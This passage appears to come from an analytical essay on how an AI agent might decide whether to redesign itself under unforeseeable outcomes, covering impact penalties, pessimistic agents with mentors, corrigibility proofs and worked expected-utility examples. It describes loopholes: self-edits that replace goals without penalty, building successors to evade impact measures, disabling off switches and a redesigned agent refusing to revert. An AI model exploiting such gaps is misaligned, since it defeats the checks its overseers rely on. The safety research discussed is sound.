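The test works well against someone who prefers whatever level of intelligence people happen to have, but less well against someone worried about unknown effects, because people learn about the therapy during the years of poisoning. Suppose they value avoiding the brain damage at 8 and expect the therapy's unknown effects to do harm worth 5. They accept the therapy, for an expected gain of 3. Years later, no such harm has appeared, and the rise in intelligence when the poison goes is worth 4, so they rightly let it happen. Without the poison, however, people considering the untried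 therapy would have compared a gain of 4 with an expected harm of 5 and refused it. All three decisions maximize expected utility, and none involves status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is medically safe, which removes much of this difficulty from their own example. How a more intelligent society would turn out is still uncertain, and the years of poisoning do not reveal that. An agent considering an untried redesign cannot assume that it is safe, but it can still use the test to check whether it is refusing because of unknown effects or out of habit. It could imagine having run the new design for ten years without trouble and ask whether it would then give something up to go back. If it would, unknown effects cannot be its only reason for refusing now.

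### Programs that avoid side effects

Researchers have built similar caution into artificial agents. A program instructed to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its instructions don't cover vases. Its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone, so they may penalize it for changing its surroundings more than the task requires.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the state s that the agent has brought about with the state s′ that would have resulted if it had done nothing:

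Penalty = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and falls to 0 if the agent can never get there. Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could have reached eight of them if it had done nothing. If its action leaves only five of those eight within reach, the penalty, ignoring delays, is 3/10. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable.

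Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced a related method, attainable utility preservation, in 2020. The agent has a main task and a set of n auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue. In a simplified form, it maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the reward for the task and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i from then on if it took action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that after doing nothing the agent could achieve 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another, while after some action it could achieve 15 and 2. The changes are 5 and 4, which average 4.5. If λ is 1, the action is worth taking only if it earns at least 4.5 more reward than doing nothing.

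The formula counts gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses, so it discourages an agent from acquiring power that its task does not need. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that their agent avoided pushing a box irretrievably into a corner. It also left its off switch working, because disabling the switch would have kept the agent running and so increased what it could achieve. In a more complex simulated world, Turner and other coworkers later found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

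Both methods can prevent harms that the designers never thought of, but not harms from effects that the agent's own model does not represent. The agent leaves the vase alone without being told that vases matter, but its model must distinguish an intact vase from a broken one. If the model does not represent an action's effect, the states the agent can reach and the goals it can achieve appear unchanged, and the penalty is zero.

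Both can also miss changes that the agent makes to itself. In attainable utility preservation, Qᵢ is usually calculated by assuming that the agent will then pursue goal i as well as it can. An edit that replaced the agent's goals without affecting its abilities would therefore change no Qᵢ and incur no penalty. The agent would be making the same mistake as the "ignorant" agents that Everitt and colleagues described, which don't account for how differently their later selves will act. A designer could instead calculate Qᵢ from what the edited agent would actually do. The penalty would then cover the change of goals, but it would also apply to useful improvements.

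Relative reachability handles a permanent redesign better if the model's states include the agent's own code. Deleting the old design would then incur a large penalty because it would make many states unreachable, and keeping a copy would avoid most of that penalty. But a state counts as reachable if the agent could get there, whether or not it would choose to. Keeping a copy therefore reduces the penalty by the same amount even if the new agent would never restore it.

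Stuart Armstrong described another loophole in 2020. An agent can build a successor to carry out its plans while keeping its own abilities as they would have been if it had done nothing. A measure based on the first agent's abilities may then show little change, however much the successor does.

Sunstein's objection also applies here, because both penalties use doing nothing as the safe baseline. That is sensible for a robot standing in a room, but not for a program steering a car round a bend, where doing nothing could cause a crash.

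### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter put the caution into the agent's beliefs instead of its rewards. Their agent considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models, adding one at a time until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of those models:

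π* = argmax over π of min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)

Here M_β is the set of models the agent has taken, and V_ν(π) is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true. The higher β is, the more models the agent must guard against. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a program already known to be safe.

Cohen and Hutter prove two results, assuming the true model is among those the agent considers. Over time, the agent does at least about as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. If β is high enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ chosen beforehand, the agent never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. This second result holds even if the designers don't know which events to worry about.

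The second result depends on the agent having some gloomy models. Suppose it gives probability 0.95 to an ordinary model, 0.04 to a slight variation, and 0.01 to a gloomy model that matches the ordinary one until the agent rewrites its goals, after which the reward is zero for ever. If β is 0.9, the agent considers only the ordinary model. If β is 0.98, it considers the first two. If β is 0.995, it considers all three, and rewriting its goals looks disastrous. Until the agent rewrites its goals, the ordinary and gloomy models make identical predictions, so no evidence can make the gloomy one less probable relative to the ordinary one.

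Of these proposals, this one comes closest to guarding against unconceived outcomes. The agent only has to consider models in which something new leads to disaster, without knowing what would go wrong. The proposal also avoids maximin's problem with a catch-all that has no lower bound, because its rewards have a fixed minimum. But that minimum is an assumption, and the agent would treat two disasters as equally bad if both gave a reward of zero. The guarantee also covers only events that would show up in the agent's record of actions and observations, so a slow change that left no trace there would not count as unprecedented.

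The pessimistic agent will usually refuse to redesign itself if redesign has never happened before, unless its mentor does it first. However, the formal model separates the agent's reasoning from the world it acts on, so the theorem assumes that the agent keeps following the pessimistic rule. If an accident or an outsider changes the rule, the guarantee no longer applies. The agent is also an idealization that would need far more computing power than any real machine has.

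The drawback of the guarantee is that the agent may never find out which new things are safe. Grant and Quiggin's modified rule would let it run a small, reversible trial, but a pessimistic agent may refuse even that if nobody has run such a trial before. A good mentor can reduce this problem by trying new things carefully, but the mentor may be no better than the agent at foreseeing their effects.

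### Asking for help and combining safeguards

More recent work has made some of these ideas less restrictive. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and apply the answers to similar situations. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its decisions become nearly as safe as the mentor's.

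The agent's safety depends on how well it judges similarity. It should ask for help when nothing in its experience resembles the present case, which would include most radical redesigns. But two edits may look alike to the agent and still differ in a way it cannot represent. If that difference makes the new edit dangerous, the agent would reuse its answer from the earlier edit without realizing that it should ask for help.

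Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extended version of attainable utility preservation as one of five objectives. The others include deferring to humans and keeping the off switch usable, and both take priority over the agent's task. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety objectives, provided it has learned each objective with a small error and plans nearly optimally. The result covers agents that create other agents, so it partly closes the loophole that Armstrong found. However, the agent's error may be large for an outcome it has never conceived, and the limit is then too weak to be useful.

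Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the objectives after someone has tampered with it. We can, however, check for violations within a fixed number of steps. This favours approving changes for a limited period and checking again before extending them.

The replay test in the 2026 Self-Healing Harness experiments is a conservative heuristic that applies directly to changes in the agent. It requires no probabilities or model of how a change works. However, it would pass an edit that made the agent lose interest in everything outside the replayed sessions.

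## One redesign decision worked through under each method

Applying the methods to a single decision shows where they disagree and why. An agent can keep its present design, try a redesign that it can undo, or adopt the redesign permanently. The numbers are illustrative. Keeping the present design is worth 0, and the redesign has four possible results.

| Result of the redesign | Probability | Value |
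|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | +10 |
| Impairment | 0.16 | −10 |
| Good surprise | 0.1 | +20 |
| Bad surprise | 0.1 | −60 |

The two surprises together form the catch-all, with a probability of 0.2. The agent cannot describe either of them, but it has estimated their values from earlier changes. The expected value of permanent adoption is

0.64 × 10 − 0.16 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 0.8

If a trial were impossible, an agent maximizing expected utility would adopt the redesign, but only just.

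### The value of a trial

Suppose a trial reduces the total value by 1 and reveals which of the four results the agent got. The agent keeps the redesign if the result is good and otherwise tries to undo it. If undoing always works, the trial is worth 0.64 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 7.4.

Undoing may fail for technical reasons, or the altered agent may refuse to go back. Let r be the chance that a bad result stays in place for either reason. The expected loss from bad results is then r × (0.16 × 10 + 0.1 × 60) = 7.6r, so

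EU(trial) = 7.4 − 7.6r

The trial is better than permanent adoption until r reaches 6.6/7.6, or about 0.87, and better than keeping the present design until r reaches 7.4/7.6, or about 0.97. These thresholds are high because the trial would be worth only 1 less than permanent adoption even if the agent never managed to undo the change.

If the technical means fail 40 per cent of the time and the altered agent independently refuses half the time, r is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The trial is then worth 2.08 and is still the best of the three options.

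These thresholds assume that r is the same for both bad results. Suppose instead that the agent can always undo an impairment but never a bad surprise. Then 38 per cent of bad results stay in place, and putting 0.38 into the formula gives the trial a value of about 4.5. Its true value is 7.4 − 6 = 1.4, because the results that can't be undone are all bad surprises, which do the most damage. An agent that estimates r from minor edits could easily overvalue the trial in this way.

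Valuing the trial also requires more information about the catch-all than valuing permanent adoption does. Steele and Stefánsson advise an agent to value the catch-all at what it expects a more aware version of itself to think it is worth, which here averages −20. The agent needs only that average to value permanent adoption. The trial's value also depends on how widely the possible values vary, because the agent can keep the change if the surprise is good. If the catch-all were certain to be worth −20, a fully reversible trial would be worth only 5.4.

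### A worse surprise and a worse present design

If the bad surprise is worth −80 instead of −60, the value of permanent adoption falls to −1.2, which is worse than keeping the present design. (The two options are equal at −68.) A fully reversible trial is still worth 7.4, because the agent can undo the change if the bad surprise occurs.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss scenario planning, in which planners map the extremes of what might happen. They suggest that one aim of such methods should be a choice that later discoveries are unlikely to overturn. A fully reversible trial meets this aim for discoveries about the size of the bad surprise, but a less reliably reversible one does not. If the bad surprise is worth −80, the trial is worth 7.4 − 9.6r, so keeping the present design is better once r exceeds 0.77.

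The present design may have problems too. Suppose its surroundings are changing in a way that makes keeping it worth −2, while the bad surprise is still worth −80. Permanent adoption, at −1.2, is now better than keeping. A fully reversible trial is worth slightly less than before, because the agent has a 0.26 chance of returning to a design worth −2:

7.4 − 0.26 × 2 = 6.88

With unreliable reversal, this becomes 6.88 − 9.08r.

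| | Bad surprise −60, keeping 0 | Bad surprise −80, keeping 0 | Bad surprise −80, keeping −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present design | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Adopt permanently | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Fully reversible trial | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.88 |
| Trial beats permanent adoption until r is | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Trial beats keeping until r is | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The agent follows the same rule in all three cases, but keeping the current design and permanently adopting the new one swap ranks twice. A fully reversible trial is best by a wide margin in all three.

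### What the cautious rules choose

Under maximin, the agent compares only the worst outcome of each option, so it keeps the present design in all three cases. Permanent adoption could end at −60 or −80. Even a fully reversible trial could leave the agent 1 worse off than doing nothing, because going back would not recover what the trial used up. By refusing the trial, the agent forgoes an expected gain of more than 7 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

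This result depends on the −2 being a certain loss. If it were the average of a 98 per cent chance of 0 and a 2 per cent chance of −100, the worst outcome would be −100 for keeping the present design and −101 for a trial. Permanent adoption would then be the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is −80.

Karni and Vierø describe a model by Alon (2014) that comes close to maximin but still uses expected utility. The agent acts as if there were one extra state in which each act has its worst consequence. Suppose the agent otherwise considers only success and impairment, with odds of four to one, and gives the extra state probability p. Permanent adoption is then worth 6 − 16p, and a fully reversible trial is worth 7 − 8p. If keeping the current design is worth 0, the agent prefers it to the trial, as maximin recommends, only when p is above 7/8.

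Alon's agent can still be too optimistic, because its extra state is never worse than the worst outcome it knows about. At p = 0.2, it values permanent adoption at 2.8. The value was 0.8 in the original example, where the bad surprise was worse than anything the agent could name.

Under Grant and Quiggin's strong rule of precaution, the agent also keeps the present design if that design is secure against surprises. Their modified rule permits the trial, provided the altered agent can and will go back. Going back subtracts 1 from the trial's value, so if no surprise appears, the trial is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

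### A fixed ratio that leaves the choice open

Reverse Bayesianism, Karni and Vierø's rule for discoveries, requires success to remain four times as probable as impairment. It does not fix the probability of the catch-all, so it does not determine whether the agent should adopt the redesign. If the catch-all had the same average value but a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.2, and the ratio stayed the same, permanent adoption would be worth −0.5 instead of 0.8.

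It also leaves open what the agent should do if it identifies the bad surprise before choosing. Suppose the agent learns what the −60 outcome would be and gives it a probability of 0.1. If it thinks that only the good surprise remains undiscovered, the other probabilities stay the same and permanent adoption is still worth 0.8. But the discovery might instead convince the agent that as much remains unknown as before. It would then keep 0.2 for a catch-all still worth −20 on average, and reduce success and impairment to 0.56 and 0.14. Permanent adoption would be worth

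5.6 − 1.4 − 6 − 4 = −5.8

The ratio is four to one in both cases.

### When the redesign changes the agent's values

The agent has so far valued every result by its present standards. Suppose the redesign would change those standards, and the agent wants to choose whichever later self would be better off by that self's own standards.

Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that such a choice may have no rational answer. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and expects to be glad of whichever choice she makes. To find out which life would be better for her, she would have to compare the satisfaction of two possible later selves with different preferences, and Baumann thinks there is no common scale for that comparison.

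The redesign faces the same difficulty, which Isaacs also raised about averaging utilities. In the case where keeping is worth −2, if permanent adoption is worth −1.2 by the new standards, adoption looks better. But doubling every number on the new scale would change −1.2 to −2.4 and make keeping look better. The value of a trial also depends on how the scales are matched, because it is the trial's benefits on the new scale minus its loss on the old one. In the original example, dividing the new scale by ten would reduce the value of a fully reversible trial from 7.4 to 0.84 − 1 = −0.16, which is worse than keeping.

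One proposed remedy, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst option a value of 0 and its best a value of 1. Baumann objects that the score a self gives an option then depends on which other options it can consider. On the agent's original scale, which runs from −60 to +20, success would score 70/80, or about 0.88. If the redesigned agent had the same values but could also conceive of an achievement worth 100, success would score only 70/160, or about 0.44, even though it is no worse than before. The rule is therefore especially unsuitable for an agent that expects its awareness to grow, even if its values stay the same.

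According to Baumann, comparing improvements instead of levels does not help, because the present self adds a third scale. Measuring happiness does not help either, because one later self may be capable of greater happiness than another, or may distinguish fifteen grades of it where the other distinguishes five.

Baumann still accepts that a self whose most important preferences are satisfied can be better off than one whose most important preferences are frustrated. Each self has an indifference point, and two selves can be compared when one is above its own point and the other is below its own. If zero marks that point on both scales, the agent can still make some of the comparisons in the case where keeping is worth −2.

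| Comparison | Does it still have a meaning? |
|---|---|
| Any two options, both judged by present values | Yes |
| Success (+10, new values) and keeping (−2, old values) | Yes, because they are on opposite sides of indifference |
| Permanent adoption (−1.2, new values) and keeping (−2, old values) | No, because both are below indifference |
| The benefits of a trial (new values) and its cost (old values) | No |

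Baumann sets Simone's present preferences aside because Simone is choosing for her future self. That may be reasonable in her case, but an agent that cares about finishing a project can ask how well each later self would serve that project. If the agent judges every result by that standard, all the original figures keep their meaning.

A change of values can still spoil a trial, even for an agent that judges by its present values. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she had not bothered, although the novel would meet the standards she has now. A redesigned agent with higher standards might likewise undo a result that its earlier self would have called a success. If g is the chance that it undoes a good result, the trial in the original example is worth

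7.4 − 7.6r − 8.4g

If the altered agent went back or stayed at random, r and g would both be 0.5 and the trial would be worth −0.6. Keeping and permanent adoption would both be better, although r is far below the earlier threshold of 0.87. The trial's value depends on whether the agent goes back in the right cases, and an agent that is merely willing to go back may not do so in those cases.

The original figures could be misleading even without a change of values. Decision theorists usually infer utilities from the gambles an agent would accept. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* argues that risk can be valuable in itself and is essential to some transformative experiences, which creates a problem for methods like Pettigrew's. If an agent accepts a gamble partly because it values taking the risk, its choice does not show how much it values success.

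### Disagreements about inputs and about principles

When two methods lead to different choices, one way to find out why is to apply both to the same probabilities and values. If they then lead to the same choice, the difference came from the inputs.

Grant and Quiggin's view that surprises are always bad and Steele and Stefánsson's finer-grained view differ mainly in their inputs. If every surprise were worth −60, permanent adoption would be worth −7.2. If the agent instead expected surprises of +10 and −10 in equal numbers, based on its record of similar changes, permanent adoption would be worth 4.8. In principle, an agent could settle this disagreement with better records. A fully reversible trial would be better in both cases, worth 5.4 in the first and 6.4 in the second.

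The dispute over reverse Bayesianism affects this choice only by changing the probabilities. Suppose the agent makes a discovery that, on Steele and Stefánsson's view, could lower the ratio of the probability of success to that of impairment from 4:1 to 3:1. The probabilities would then be 0.6 and 0.2, and permanent adoption would be worth 0, the same as keeping. A defender of the fixed ratio would still value permanent adoption at 0.8.

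Maximin and expected utility are different principles, so they can lead to different choices even when every number in the example is the same. DiGiovanni's rule, which compares options across a range of values, differs from both. If the bad surprise could be worth anything from −80 to −60, permanent adoption would be worth between −1.2 and 0.8, while keeping the current design would be worth 0. DiGiovanni's rule would not rank these two options, but an agent with a single best estimate would choose between them. A fully reversible trial is worth 7.4 across the whole range, so it would rank above both options under either approach.

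Whether to judge a redesign by the agent's present or later values is also a question of principle. From more evidence about the redesign, the agent could learn what its later self will want, but not how much weight to give those wants.
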